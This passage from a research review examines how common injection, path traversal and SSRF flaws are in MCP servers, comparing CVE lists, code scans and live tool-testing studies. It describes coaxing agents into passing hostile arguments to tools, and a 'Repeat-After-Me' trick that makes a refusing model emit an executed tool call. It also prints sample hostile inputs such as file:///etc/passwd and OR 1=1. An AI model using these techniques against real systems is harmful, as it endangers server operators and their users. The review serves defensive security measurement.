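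Noqta reports that 43 per cent of analysed *servers* are vulnerable to command injection. That figure may come from a separate test, but it is easy to confuse with the share of published CVEs that are injections. Thirteen injections among 30 CVEs would also be 43 per cent, but they would involve at most 13 flaws, however many servers exist, whereas thousands of servers would need repair if 43 per cent of them were vulnerable.

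MCP Blog (2026) is a rival list meant to include every confirmed MCP-related CVE published in the first three months of 2026. Only one of its first nine entries is a command injection. Only two of the nine have a CVSS score, and two have an asterisk in place of the end of the CVE number, so readers can't look them up. These entries don't support the 43 per cent figure, but nine are too few to refute it.

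The same list appears to overlap with what Sun and colleagues found. It includes an SSRF flaw in a server called a11y-mcp that also appears to be in their table of discoveries. It records an SQL injection in mcp-data-vis, for which their table lists a command injection. These may be two flaws or one flaw with two labels. The researchers masked the CVE numbers in their table, so the records can't be matched with certainty.

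Even a complete list would need a rule for dating each vulnerability. Endor Labs, a software security company, notes that the three Git server flaws found by Cyata became widely known on 20 January 2026. Their CVE numbers begin with 2025, so whether they fall within the 60 days depends on whether the count uses publicity or CVE numbers.

The list of 30 therefore can't be reproduced from these accounts, and the 43 per cent figure is best left unused. The overall rate is still believable. Girnus and colleagues counted 95 CVEs for 2025, an average of about 16 every 60 days, and forecast 180 to 280 for 2026, or 30 to 46 every 60 days.

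## What scans of source code find

Vulnerability databases list only reported flaws. To estimate how common a flaw is, researchers have to examine all the servers on a list, or a fair sample of them. The share of a stated population of servers that has the flaw is called its prevalence. Many MCP servers have public code, so researchers can download thousands of them and search the code automatically without running it. This is called static analysis. The results range from less than 1 per cent to 82 per cent, mainly because the scanners counted different things.

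### Functions, patterns and taint flows

The simplest scan looks for functions that a developer could misuse, such as those that open files or start a shell. A pattern scan looks for suspicious uses of those functions, such as a shell command made by joining strings. Taint analysis looks for complete taint flows, so it also has to recognise any check along the way. CodeQL can do this, and *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) applied it to open-source MCP servers. Sun and colleagues, in VIPER-MCP, also confirmed their findings with working attacks.

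These methods would differ in how they treat the note reader from the worked example. The table uses a hypothetical pattern that matches any tool argument joined to a folder's path.

| Program | Function scan | Pattern scan | Taint analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty note reader | Counted | Flagged | Flagged, unless the scanner trusts the faulty check |
| Corrected note reader | Counted | Flagged | Not flagged, if the scanner recognises the check |
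| Program that opens only its own settings file | Counted | Not flagged | Not flagged |

A scanner's precision is the share of its findings that are real flaws, and its recall is the share of real flaws it finds. Researchers can estimate precision by inspecting a sample of the findings. Recall is much harder to estimate because researchers would have to know about the flaws the scanner missed.

### Use of risky functions

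Endor Labs checked 2,614 MCP implementations for functions related to path traversal and injection (Kennedy 2026, *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure*). Of these implementations, 82 per cent had file operations "prone to Path Traversal", 67 per cent had functions related to code injection, 34 per cent had functions related to command injection, and 6 per cent had functions related to SQL injection.

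Articles that say 82 per cent of servers are vulnerable to path traversal make a much stronger claim than Endor Labs did. The corrected note reader would count towards the 82 per cent because it opens files, and so would a server that reads only its own settings. The same caution applies to the 34 per cent, since a server can start another program safely. Endor Labs' wording is easy to misread because "prone to" describes a type of file operation but can seem to describe the server.

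The 82 per cent is closer to an upper limit, because a program that never opens a file cannot have a path traversal flaw. Even so, it may be too low, since the dangerous call can be in someone else's code. The shell call behind the mcp-remote flaw, for example, was in a separate package.

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports a far lower figure than Endor Labs for what sounds like the same thing. Of 8,060 servers, 11.2 per cent contained code that potentially called sensitive functions. But 43 per cent of that group involved authentication services, so the study largely measured access to sensitive resources, while Endor Labs measured the use of functions associated with particular weaknesses. A server that handles logins correctly would still count towards the 11.2 per cent, so the figure doesn't show how many servers have a flaw,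 though it helps to estimate how much harm a compromised server could do.

The two studies also compiled their lists of servers differently. Guo and colleagues collected 17,630 entries from six online directories and discarded more than half as invalid, duplicated or of little value. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service, searched GitHub for keywords and scored each project on evidence such as its import statements, which left 17,845 likely servers. The share of flawed servers may differ between a list that includes abandoned experiments and one that excludes them.

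### The 7.2 per cent figure

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, collected 1,899 servers from Anthropic's official list and from GitHub projects that used an MCP development kit. To exclude toy projects, they removed every project with fewer than ten GitHub stars. They then ran SonarQube, a general-purpose code checker, on the remaining 583 servers. Their best-known result is that 42 of these, or 7.2 per cent, contained a general vulnerability.

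Half of the 42 had exposed credentials, such as an access key for a paid AI service left in the code. The other categories included missing access control and weak transport security. None of the categories was command injection, SQL injection or path traversal. The closest was "input validation issues", which affected one of the servers (0.2 per cent). Hasan and colleagues matched this category to a CWE number for mistakes in reading XML documents.

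Many of the findings were outside tool handlers. Only five servers had more than five vulnerabilities, and all were larger products that had added MCP as an extra feature. In those products, 85 per cent of the vulnerabilities were in `.yaml` files, which mostly hold deployment settings.

SonarQube probably missed injection flaws in the 583 servers. Girnus and colleagues found mostly command and code injection in the CVE records for MCP servers, although some of those flaws may have been in servers outside the sample. SonarQube also found nothing in the official servers, which companies maintain for their own products, but Akamai later found serious flaws in servers of that kind.

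Hasan and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies, in which 46 per cent of Python packages had at least one security issue and 40 per cent of JavaScript packages depended on code with known vulnerabilities. The difference does not mean that MCP servers are safer, because the studies used different methods and the JavaScript figure concerns flaws in dependencies. The MCP servers were also small, with a median of about 925 lines, so a scanner had less code to find flaws in.

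The paper's abstract mentions the 1,899 servers just before the 7.2 per cent, and later authors have taken the percentage as a share of all 1,899. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 1,899 servers in which 7.2 per cent had general vulnerabilities, which would be about 137 servers instead of 42. It also lists inadequate input sanitisation among the common vulnerabilities, citing a paper that found an input validation issue in one server.

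### Matches inside tools

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, came closer to measuring flaws in tool handlers. Their program, MCPInspect, first runs Semgrep, a pattern scanner, with its default rules for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. It then finds the tools a server defines, follows them into imported files and the functions they call, and checks whether each Semgrep match lies within a tool's code. In one server for drawing charts, it found a tool that passed its argument directly to `eval`.

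MCPInspect identified 833 vulnerable servers, about 2.7 per cent of the approximately 31,000 listings from which Li and Gao could extract tools. Those listings came from four registries, and the share varied from 1.2 per cent in MCP Store to 4.4 per cent in mcp.so. Dividing 833 by all 67,057 listings that Li and Gao collected from six registries gives only 1.2 per cent, but that total includes listings they did not scan or could not extract tools from.

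A server can also count more than once, because registries overlap. Guo and colleagues found that 41.9 per cent of projects appeared in several directories, and Li and Gao note that some of their own listings led to the same code. The 833 could therefore include many duplicates.

To estimate precision, Li and Gao read the code of 41 of the 377 servers flagged in mcp.so. They judged 37 to be vulnerable, a precision of 90 per cent. With a sample of that size, the true precision could plausibly be from about 77 to 96 per cent. They counted a finding as real if a tool argument flowed straight into a dangerous operation without validation. A tool meant to run whatever command it receives would meet that test, so some of the 37 may have been working as designed.

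The result is the best of these early estimates for tool code, but it combines every type of flaw that Semgrep's rules cover, so it can't be split into path traversal and command injection. It also excludes flaws that the rules missed and tools that MCPInspect could not extract because the server creates them from a list while running.

### A census of the public registry

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the official MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. About four-fifths gave the address of a GitHub repository, but more than 2,500 of those repositories no longer existed. Kraishan downloaded 248,817 files, enough to scan 14,353 servers, or 66 per cent of the registry. To keep the task manageable, Kraishan took at most 40 files from each repository, giving priority to the main program and tool handlers.

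The scanner searched for 31 patterns in eight classes. Each pattern was a regular expression, a formula for matching text, with exceptions for comments and other harmless matches. The scanner flagged 2,183 servers (15.2 per cent) for at least one problem and 1,599 (11.1 per cent) for at least one that Kraishan rated high severity.

Kraishan then checked 294 findings by hand, along with 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. The paper's abstract counts all 414 as findings. Kraishan checked 42 findings from each of seven classes. The eighth class, hidden instructions in tool descriptions, had no findings to check.

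| Class | Servers flagged | Share of scanned servers | Real findings out of 42 | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 1,373 | 9.57% | 30 | 6.83% |
| Dependency without a fixed version | 425 | 2.96% | 39 | 2.75% |
| Unvalidated web request (SSRF) | 191 | 1.33% | 30 | 0.95% |
| Command or code injection | 152 | 1.06% | 7 | 0.18% |
| Excessive permissions | 127 | 0.88% | 10 | 0.21% |
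| Insecure handling of secrets | 99 | 0.69% | 16 | 0.26% |
| Forwarding a caller's access token | 98 | 0.68% | 33 | 0.54% |

Precision was high for problems that a scan can identify from a short piece of text, such as a dependency without a fixed version. It was low for command injection because a line that starts a shell is dangerous only if hostile input can reach it, which usually depends on code elsewhere.

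### Correcting for false alarms

To correct each result, Kraishan multiplied the share of servers flagged by the precision measured for that class:

```
corrected prevalence = (servers flagged / servers scanned) × precision
```

For command injection, the scanner flagged 152 of 14,353 servers, and 7 of the 42 findings in the sample were real:

```
(152 / 14,353) × (7 / 42) = 1.06% × 0.167 = 0.18%
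```

That is about 25 servers. Kraishan's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.32 per cent, or roughly 13 to 46 servers.

After the correction, command injection drops from well ahead of token forwarding to well behind it. Kraishan therefore argues that raw percentages from different scanners are not comparable unless researchers measure precision for each class. The argument is sound, and it applies to most of the earlier figures. Li and Gao did measure precision, but their 90 per cent covers all types of flaw together, so the rate for command injection could be much lower. Different scanners can also give different results for the same servers. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) is a large study of scanner reliability.

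### What the 0.18 per cent leaves out

The formula can only lower an estimate. It removes false alarms but does not account for flaws that the scanner missed, so Kraishan describes the corrected figures as lower bounds.

Kraishan found two real problems that the scanner had missed, both involving token forwarding, in the 120 files where it had found nothing. None of these files contained a command injection, which is reassuring, but the rest could still contain a meaningful number.

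If a share *p* of all such files contained a command injection, the chance of finding none in 120 randomly chosen files would be (1 − *p*)¹²⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 2.5 per cent. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If *n* checks find nothing, the upper 95 per cent limit on *p* is about 3/*n*, which here is 3/120, or 2.5 per cent.

The 2.5 per cent limit is a share of files and the published estimate of 0.18 per cent is a share of servers, so the two can't be compared directly. Since Kraishan downloaded an average of about 19 files per repository, even a very low rate per file could affect many servers. If one in 1,000 unflagged files contained a command injection, a check of 120 files would find none about 89 per cent of the time, but the census would contain roughly 245 such files. If each was in a different repository, almost 2 per cent of repositories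 would have a command injection that the scanner missed, about ten times the published estimate. The true number may be much lower, but the sample is too small to tell.

The sample suggests that the scanner missed most token-forwarding flaws. It missed the flaw in two of the 120 files, or 1.7 per cent. If those files were typical, about 4,000 of the unflagged files would contain the flaw, although the scanner flagged only 98 servers for it. Even at 0.5 per cent, the lower end of Kraishan's interval for the miss rate, more than 1,200 unflagged files would contain it.

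Kraishan reports recall of 0.94 to 1.00 "within the labeled sample". The 0.94 matches 33 real findings in the token class and the two misses, or 33 of 35. But the sample contained 42 of the token findings and only 120 of more than 240,000 unflagged files, so it greatly underrepresents the files where missed flaws would be. Kraishan acknowledges that the study cannot determine recall for the whole population, yet calls the miss rate small. The rate is not small compared with a prevalence of 0.54 per cent.

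The corrected figures are also too low because Kraishan measured precision for individual findings and then applied it to servers. Flagged servers had about two findings each, counting all classes, and Kraishan checked no more than one per server. A server whose sampled finding was a false alarm may have had a real flaw elsewhere.

The labels are uncertain because Kraishan assigned them all alone. Kraishan followed written rules and counted undecidable cases as false alarms, which again tends to lower the estimate. The sample had only seven real command injections, so if a second reviewer had accepted two more, the estimate would have risen from 0.18 to 0.23 per cent. That change is small compared with the uncertainty about missed flaws.

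The census does not cover path traversal or SQL injection, because the catalogue has no class for either. The faulty note reader would have produced no finding, and neither would the early versions of Anthropic's Filesystem server, unless something else in their code matched a pattern. The overall estimate that 7.6 per cent of servers have a high-severity problem also excludes these flaws, and most of that figure comes from network exposure.

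Kraishan concludes that unsafe default settings are a bigger problem in the registry than injected shell commands. The evidence supports this well for flaws that the patterns can detect, since network exposure is common and most of the sampled findings were real. But the 0.18 per cent figure is not a reliable measure of how common command injection is in MCP servers, and it is even weaker evidence that tool handlers are generally safe.

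### What predicted a finding

Users often choose software by its popularity, and GitHub stars are the most visible measure of it. In the census, a server's number of stars had almost no correlation with its number of findings. The share of servers with a high-severity finding was highest in the second-least popular tenth (18.6 per cent) and lowest in the most popular tenth (7.5 per cent). Between those two tenths, it rose and fell without a clear trend.

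Popular servers also tend to have more code, which could hide a benefit of popularity. Kraishan therefore used a statistical model to compare servers of similar size and age. In this model, the odds of a high-severity finding were about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for an otherwise identical server with none. Doubling the number of files raised the odds by roughly 60 per cent. Older repositories and archived ones also had higher odds, while recent maintenance and having a licence made no reliable difference.

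Together, these factors explained little of the variation between servers, so a user can't learn much about a server's security from its GitHub page. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* similarly found, from 9,695 servers, that popularity, recent activity and verification badges did not reliably indicate security. Verified servers averaged nearly as many issues as unverified ones.

However, Kraishan's model predicts scanner findings, many of which were false alarms. A larger program gives the scanner's patterns more text to match, so part of the effect of size may come from the scanning method. Network exposure also affected 1,373 of the 1,599 servers with a high-severity finding, and a factor that predicts whether a server accepts connections from strangers may not predict whether it handles file paths correctly.

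Changes between versions were a stronger warning sign. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 41 per cent had changed what they advertised, for example by rewriting a description, while keeping the same identifiers. These servers had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests, but cannot confirm from the data, that both the changes and the findings reflect careless development.

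These changes also limit how long any scan stays useful. Half of the servers that changed did so on the day of their first release. Of the servers with several versions, 370 (about 4 per cent) moved their network address to a different host but kept their name in the registry. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the code at the new address may differ from the code that a researcher scanned. The registry does not record tool definitions, so a user can't check there whether a server still offers the same tools.

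## What tests that run the tools find

A source code scan can flag a dangerous line without showing that hostile input reaches it. Researchers can test this by starting the server, calling the tool with a hostile argument and watching what happens. A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw, but a failed one is much weaker evidence of safety, since the server may have needed a password that the tester lacked, or a different input might have worked. Published results range from one flaw in several hundred repositories to flaws in more than 40 per cent of servers, depending on which servers ran, what the testers counted and how hard they tried.

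### From a taint flow to a working attack

VIPER-MCP, which Sun and colleagues published in May 2026, first uses CodeQL to search the source code for taint flows from tool arguments to any of 367 sinks.

One flow it found was in lanhu-mcp, a server for managing project messages. A tool called `lanhu_say` takes a web address, extracts the project number from it and joins that number to a file path. The developer expected a number but never checked for one, so the extracted value could contain `../`.

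A CodeQL alert gives a file and a line, but a tester also needs to know which tool to call. VIPER-MCP therefore makes a second pass, which finds the smallest function containing the flagged line and matches it to a tool. On a test set of 130 servers with known flaws, VIPER-MCP triggered a flaw in 120 with the second pass and in 85 without it.

VIPER-MCP then starts the server and connects a live agent to it. A language model writes plain-language requests meant to make the agent call the suspect tool with a hostile value. Monitoring code attached to the dangerous functions records what reaches them, so the result does not depend on the agent's account of its actions. In the large scan, Sun and colleagues counted a flaw only if the attack also had a visible effect.

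Agents often rewrote hostile arguments into harmless ones before sending them to the server. The two attacks that Sun and colleagues describe in most detail took five and eight rounds of four requests each. An attacker who plants a document for someone's assistant to read doesn't get the feedback that these rounds provided. The example requests also address the agent directly, as a user would, which is probably easier than hiding an instruction in a document that the agent reads for another purpose. The results are good evidence that a model can pass a hostile value to vulnerable code, but they do not measure how often planted text would succeed.

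### 106 flaws and an unknown denominator

Sun and colleagues collected 47,647 public repositories, removed clients, development kits, documentation and copies of other projects, and kept 39,884 servers in the languages that VIPER-MCP handles. They found 106 previously unknown flaws in these servers, or 0.27 per 100.

This is a count of discoveries rather than a prevalence estimate. VIPER-MCP can confirm a flaw only in a server it can launch, and some servers depend on outside services that were unavailable during the scan. Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the 39,884 servers ran. The count also excludes flaws that were already public and covers only command injection, path traversal and SSRF.

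VIPER-MCP failed on ten of the 130 servers in the test set, a reported miss rate of 7.7 per cent. But 67 of the 130 were in the set because VIPER-MCP had discovered their flaws, so on those servers the test mainly measured whether it could find the same flaws again. The other 63 had flaws reported by other people. If all ten misses were among them, the miss rate there was 16 per cent. Even that could be too low for servers in general, because Sun and colleagues left out servers in unsupported languages and got all 63 to run. They attribute the misses to types of flaw that VIPER-MCP does not look for, such as SQL injection.

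The same test set favoured VIPER-MCP, which had supplied half of the test cases, over its competitors. MCPSafetyScanner, which probes servers without reading their code, missed 64 per cent of the vulnerable servers, and Cisco's MCP Scanner missed 73 per cent.

The evidence on false alarms is more convincing. Two security experts examined another 130 servers and found no exploitable flaw of the three types. VIPER-MCP flagged none of these servers, while MCPSafetyScanner flagged 43 per cent and Cisco's scanner 25 per cent. By the rule of three, VIPER-MCP's true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent.

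The number of servers in which a test confirms flaws also depends on which language model writes the attacks. VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in 120 of the 130 vulnerable servers with GPT-5.4, but in no more than 88 with any combination of five other models. With Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the attacks, it triggered flaws in at most two servers because the model usually refused. The choice of agent under attack mattered much less. With GPT-5.4-mini writing the attacks, the total stayed between 83 and 88 for all five agents, so they offered similar protection. A test may find no flaw in a vulnerable server because the model writing the attacks was unsuited to the task.

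### A call that the model only repeated

Ananto and colleagues, whose ToFu system dates from October 2026, set aside whether a model will cooperate and submit hostile arguments directly to the tools. They justify this with a demonstration called Repeat-After-Me.

In one test, researchers connected Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to the LangGraph orchestrator and gave it two dummy tools, one of them named `launch_missiles`. They instructed the model to decline dangerous requests. The attacker asked it to repeat a piece of text formatted as a tool call. At first the model refused but quoted the text in its reply, and LangGraph did not treat the quotation as a call. After a second request, the model output only the call, and LangGraph ran the tool with the attacker's exact arguments. The model then replied that it could not help, although the tool had already run.

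Ananto and colleagues reproduced the behaviour in six orchestrators. Their detailed example uses one small model and tools that do nothing, and they report no success rate for it, so it is weak evidence of how often the trick would work on current assistants. It does support the narrower point that a tool call may have taken place even when the model refuses in the conversation. A tool handler therefore cannot rely on the model to have filtered the arguments.

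### How a description becomes a security check

Testing a file tool requires knowing which files it should refuse to open. ToFu gets this from the tool's description, which the developer wrote to help a model choose between tools. A description such as "file within the workspace" implies that the tool should refuse files outside the workspace, a limit that the argument's type, string, does not express.

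ToFu has 74 checks. Each one specifies the kind of argument it applies to, the hostile inputs to try, the rule the tool should follow and the evidence that would reveal a violation. A language model reads the tool's description and selects the relevant checks. For checks on hostile inputs, it also decides whether the tool should return an error, return something harmless such as an empty list, or accept the input as normal. Ordinary code, rather than the model, then decides whether the tool has failed.

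The server webpage-screenshot-mcp, which takes pictures of web pages, shows the process:

```
Argument:       url
Description:    "The URL of the webpage to screenshot"
Hostile input:  file:///etc/passwd
Rule:           the tool must return an error
Result:         a picture of the file, with a message reporting success
```

The server checked only that the argument was a valid address, then passed it to a browser, which can open local files as well as websites. Given the address of a folder, the browser produced a picture of the folder's contents. Nothing crashed, and the result was a violation only because the description used the word "webpage".

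ToFu fuzzes each tool for 60 seconds, automatically altering inputs and keeping those that reach new parts of the program. In Python servers, it also monitors the functions that open files, run commands and make connections, so it can check whether the resolved path of each opened file is inside the permitted folder. In JavaScript servers, it usually relies on the tool's reply, which is weaker evidence because a tool can accept a hostile path without doing anything harmful with it.

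ToFu's results depend heavily on which checks it applies. A full run reported 100 possible path traversals, but a run without the model's selections reported none, because ToFu checks for path traversal only when the model selects that check. Applying all 74 checks to every tool more than doubled the number of reports, but more than 90 per cent of the reports on tools that only this run flagged were false.

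Tests that rely on a tool's description can miss dangerous behavior. If the description allows the tool to read any file, reading a private key is not a violation. A developer could therefore remove a finding by rewriting the description without changing the code, which would make the user no safer.

### From 1,778 repositories to 273 servers

Ananto and colleagues began with an existing collection of MCP projects and lost most of them before testing began.

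| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Records in the collection | 13,875 |
| At least ten GitHub stars, not archived, not a client, duplicates removed | 2,222 |
| Written in Python or JavaScript | 1,847 |
| Downloaded and scanned | 1,778 |
| At least one tool found in the code | 1,404 |
| Installed and able to list its tools | 482 |
| Ran at least one tool call | 417 |
| Completed at least one call successfully | 273 |

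Only 15 per cent of the 1,778 downloaded repositories reached the last stage. Many of the others failed to install, crashed when they started, or needed an account or another service. The remaining 15 per cent are not a fair sample of MCP servers, because a server that converts files on the user's own disk is much easier to test than one that connects to a company's database.

The last stage may also have removed servers that correctly refused every hostile input, because Ananto and colleagues required at least one tool to return success on such an input.

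ToFu found bugs in 118 of the 273 servers, or 43 per cent. Only three of these bugs were command injections, so the match with the often-repeated figure of 43 per cent for shell injection is a coincidence. As a share of all 1,778 downloaded repositories, the rate is 6.6 per cent, but that counts every untested server as free of bugs.

### What the 253 bugs were

ToFu first reported 508 candidates in 147 servers. Ananto and colleagues reproduced them by hand and read the code, then rejected 103 as not vulnerable and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs. Only about 20 per cent of the candidates were false alarms.

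| Type of bug | What the tool does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | Returns hostile markup unchanged | 115 |
| Path traversal | Reads or writes a file outside the permitted area | 64 |
| Log injection | Lets the input add false lines to a log | 58 |
| SSRF | Connects to an address it should refuse | 7 |
| Data exfiltration | Reads a sensitive file and sends it out in the same call | 5 |
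| Command injection | Runs part of the input as a command | 3 |
| Leftover file | Leaves a temporary file on the disk | 1 |

Reflected output and log injection make up 68 per cent of the total, and their harm depends on how the replies and logs are used. A script in a tool's reply can run only if another program displays the reply as a web page. A false line in a log matters if someone relies on that log, but Ananto and colleagues rate the bug as low impact if the text goes only to debugging output. Their breakdown does not list these low-impact cases separately.

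Path traversal is the most common of the more serious types. The 64 bugs affect at most 23 per cent of the servers, and probably fewer, because some servers had several. The three command injections affect at most about 1 per cent. The tests found no SQL injection, but this is weak evidence of good database code, because a server that needs a separate database usually can't complete a call without one.

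Some servers also damaged the machine testing them. UltimateCoderMCP deleted files outside its workspace, and obsidian-mcp followed a malicious path out of the user's collection of notes. tmux-mcp closed terminal sessions it had not opened, and DesktopCommanderMCP started processes without limit. Ananto and colleagues recommend running such tests only in a sandbox.

More testing would probably have found more bugs. ToFu found 231 of the 253 bugs within the standard 60 seconds per tool. The other 22 appeared only in longer runs, which covered just 34 servers, and one took 70 minutes to find. Results also varied between short runs. Three runs produced 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three. A server that passes one short run may therefore still have these bugs.

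### Six tools on the same servers

Ananto and colleagues ran five other tools on the same 273 servers. This avoids the differences between samples that make most published percentages hard to compare.

| Tool | Method | Servers flagged | Share | Also flagged by ToFu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A language model reviews each tool | 119 | 44% | 71 |
| ToFu | Calls tools with hostile arguments | 118 | 43% | – |
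| CodeQL | Searches the code for insecure patterns and data flows | 95 | 35% | 56 |
| ToolFuzz | Looks for errors when an agent uses the tools | 92 | 34% | 56 |
| VIPER-MCP, taint analysis | Traces arguments to dangerous functions | 48 | 18% | 36 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Examines tool descriptions and code | 46 | 17% | 23 |
| VIPER-MCP, confirmed | Triggers the flaw through an agent | 11 | 4% | 7 |

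At least one testing tool flagged 206 of the 273 servers, or 75 per cent, but that is not the share with a security flaw. ToFu's total includes only findings that remained after manual review, while most of the other totals are unchecked. ToolFuzz tests whether an agent can use a tool correctly, so many of its reports are not about security.

Counts for the same server can differ widely. CodeQL raised 59 alerts for a Google Workspace server, where ToFu found nothing. Most of the CodeQL rules that fired had little to do with tool arguments, and ToFu could complete calls to only one tool because the test machine had no Google account. On a server for the Sitecore publishing system, ToFu ran all 123 tools, but 122 never completed a call successfully, mostly because they could not log in. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged seven of those tools from their code. Some of its findings could be real, but confirming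 them by running the server requires the Sitecore system behind it.

The four servers that VIPER-MCP exploited but ToFu did not flag all had tools that run code by design. One runs AppleScript, a language for controlling a Mac. The agent used it to read a system file, and VIPER-MCP's automated judge counted this as an exploit. Ananto and colleagues consider it the tool's intended use. Sun and colleagues' own definition excludes tools designed for privileged operations, so these four servers should probably not count. Without them, VIPER-MCP's total falls from 11 servers to seven, or 2.6 per cent.

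### Why one tool produced two very different rates

VIPER-MCP confirmed exploits in 4.0 per cent of these servers but found 0.27 flaws per 100 repositories in its own scan, a fifteenfold difference. Much of the gap may arise because the two rates have different denominators.

All 273 servers in the comparison had already completed a tool call. If the same 15 per cent of the 39,884 repositories in the large scan could run, the rate among runnable servers would be:

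```
39,884 × 0.154 ≈ 6,100 servers
106 / 6,100 ≈ 1.7 flaws per 100 servers
```

The true share that ran could be quite different, so this is only an illustration. But with only seven undisputed exploits among the 273 servers, random variation alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 1 to 5 per cent. That range includes 1.7 per cent, so the two studies may not disagree.

The large scan also counted only new flaws, while the comparison could include known ones. The scan included projects with few or no stars, which the comparison left out.

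The same tool can give different results on the same server. Sun and colleagues report a confirmed SSRF flaw in directus-mcp. When Ananto and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on that server, its taint analysis flagged a flaw, but its agent sent only a harmless public address and confirmed nothing. In paper-search-mcp, ToFu and every other tool except Cisco's flagged the same path traversal, but VIPER-MCP's agent again failed to confirm it.

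The results of VIPER-MCP and ToFu differ partly because they count different kinds of bugs. VIPER-MCP looks only for path traversal, SSRF and command injection, and counting only those reduces ToFu's total from 253 bugs to 74. Test effort explains more of the gap. ToFu can call a tool directly over 2,000 times in a minute, while VIPER-MCP had ten rounds to get an agent to send the right value.

ToFu's result is more useful for judging direct attacks over the network, which its tests resemble. VIPER-MCP's tests are closer to prompt injection, so its result is more useful for that kind of attack, although the tests allow more attempts than a real attacker would usually get. Neither total measures the risk of an attack, because neither study observed how often real attackers try.

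### Testing servers on the open internet

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested servers that other people were already running. This avoids having to install them, and it can reveal faults in how an operator configured a server as well as faults in its code. Padilla collected addresses from eleven sources, including package registries, MCP directories and internet scans, and confirmed 640 MCP servers in July 2026. A testing program called Corvus then examined 414 of them, calling their tools directly rather than through a language model.

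Padilla reported 68 flaws in the 414 servers after manual review. One server can have several flaws, so the number of vulnerable servers may be lower than 68. The study's counts by category, such as command injection on 38 servers and SSRF on 29, are findings from the testing program, not a breakdown of the 68. Padilla has not measured the program's precision and advises readers to treat the counts as estimates.

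The sample is again not random. Some of the 226 untested servers had gone offline, and others immediately refused the test program's requests. The tested servers may therefore have been less well protected than the untested ones. The 640 are also a small fraction of the roughly 21,000 MCP endpoints found in an earlier scan by Censys, a company that maps the internet.

Padilla's best-known figure is that 91.8 per cent of tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way to grant a program limited access to an account. However, a server without OAuth may still require a key or a password. In the one measurement for which Padilla gives a count, 106 of 464 servers (23 per cent) let a caller use their tools with no credentials, which is a better guide to how many servers a stranger can attack directly.

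### How far timing and response size prove a flaw

To avoid harming other people's systems, Padilla looked for indirect signs of a flaw and did not read or keep stolen data. Many of these signs have more than one explanation.

| Type of flaw | Sign that Corvus looked for | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A reply much larger than usual | A search that treats the hostile text as a broader query |
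| SSRF | A delay of more than five seconds, or internal data in the reply | A connection attempt that failed slowly |
| Path traversal | A reply of a different length, or signs of a file system | An error message |
| Command injection | The hostile text in the reply, a delay, or a shell error | A tool that repeats its input |

The SQL injection was in lectorium-corpus-mcp, which searches a collection of documents. Padilla added a condition that is always true, `OR 1=1`, and received a much larger reply than usual. The injection may have made the database return every row, but some search tools treat "OR" as a request for broader results, which could also explain the larger reply. A stronger test would send two nearly identical inputs, one with a true condition and one with a false condition, and check that the replies differ in the way SQL conditions would cause. The maintainer released a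 patch, which makes it more likely that the flaw was real.

The evidence for SSRF is weaker. A server called epwforge had a tool that fetched any address. Padilla gave it the address of Amazon's metadata service, which provides cloud servers with information about themselves and sometimes access keys. The reply took 11.9 seconds, versus 0.3 seconds for a baseline request. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the metadata service and, by implication, that its keys were accessible.

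The delay suggests that the tool tried an address it should have refused, and the maintainer later limited the tool to approved sites, but the delay does not show that an attacker could have obtained any keys. A metadata service normally answers almost immediately, so a wait of nearly 12 seconds could mean that the server tried to connect and gave up. The paper also describes the baseline both as a request to an unreachable address and as a harmless request. If it was harmless, the test may only have compared a successful connection with a failed one.

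Testers can get better evidence without touching private data by making the tool contact a machine they control. If that machine receives a request, the tool has sent one to an address the tester chose. Corvus includes such a test, but Padilla's account of epwforge mentions only the delay. A request to the tester's machine does not prove that the tool can reach an internal system, so testers have to check that separately.

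Many tools repeat their input, as the 115 reflected-output bugs in ToFu's results suggest, so finding the hostile text in a reply is poor evidence of command injection. A tester can instead inject a command that does a simple calculation whose answer does not appear in the input, much as Liu and colleagues did with chatbots in LLMSmith.

Padilla reviewed all the high-confidence findings alone. At the time of writing, 49 of the 68 advisories were still confidential, so outsiders could check only 19. The servers were also hard to re-examine, because 193 of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July were unreachable three days later. The study is good evidence that exploitable flaws exist in servers on the open internet, but it can't give a reliable rate for any one type of flaw.

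### The same SSRF flaw in five organisations

SSRF also turned up in servers from large organisations with their own security teams. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports five fixes that followed warnings from Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher. The fixes came from Google, JPMorgan, the database maker Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM, and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Each server built a web request from an address or path that an agent supplied, without checking where the request would end up.

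Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases had a flaw, CVE-2026-14540, that let a hostile path send the server's requests to internal systems. The program did not check the IP address it was connecting to, and it did not restrict redirects. A permitted site can redirect a request to an internal machine, so checking only the first address is not enough. Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked IP addresses and protection against DNS rebinding. The flaw had a severity score of 8.0 and affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0.

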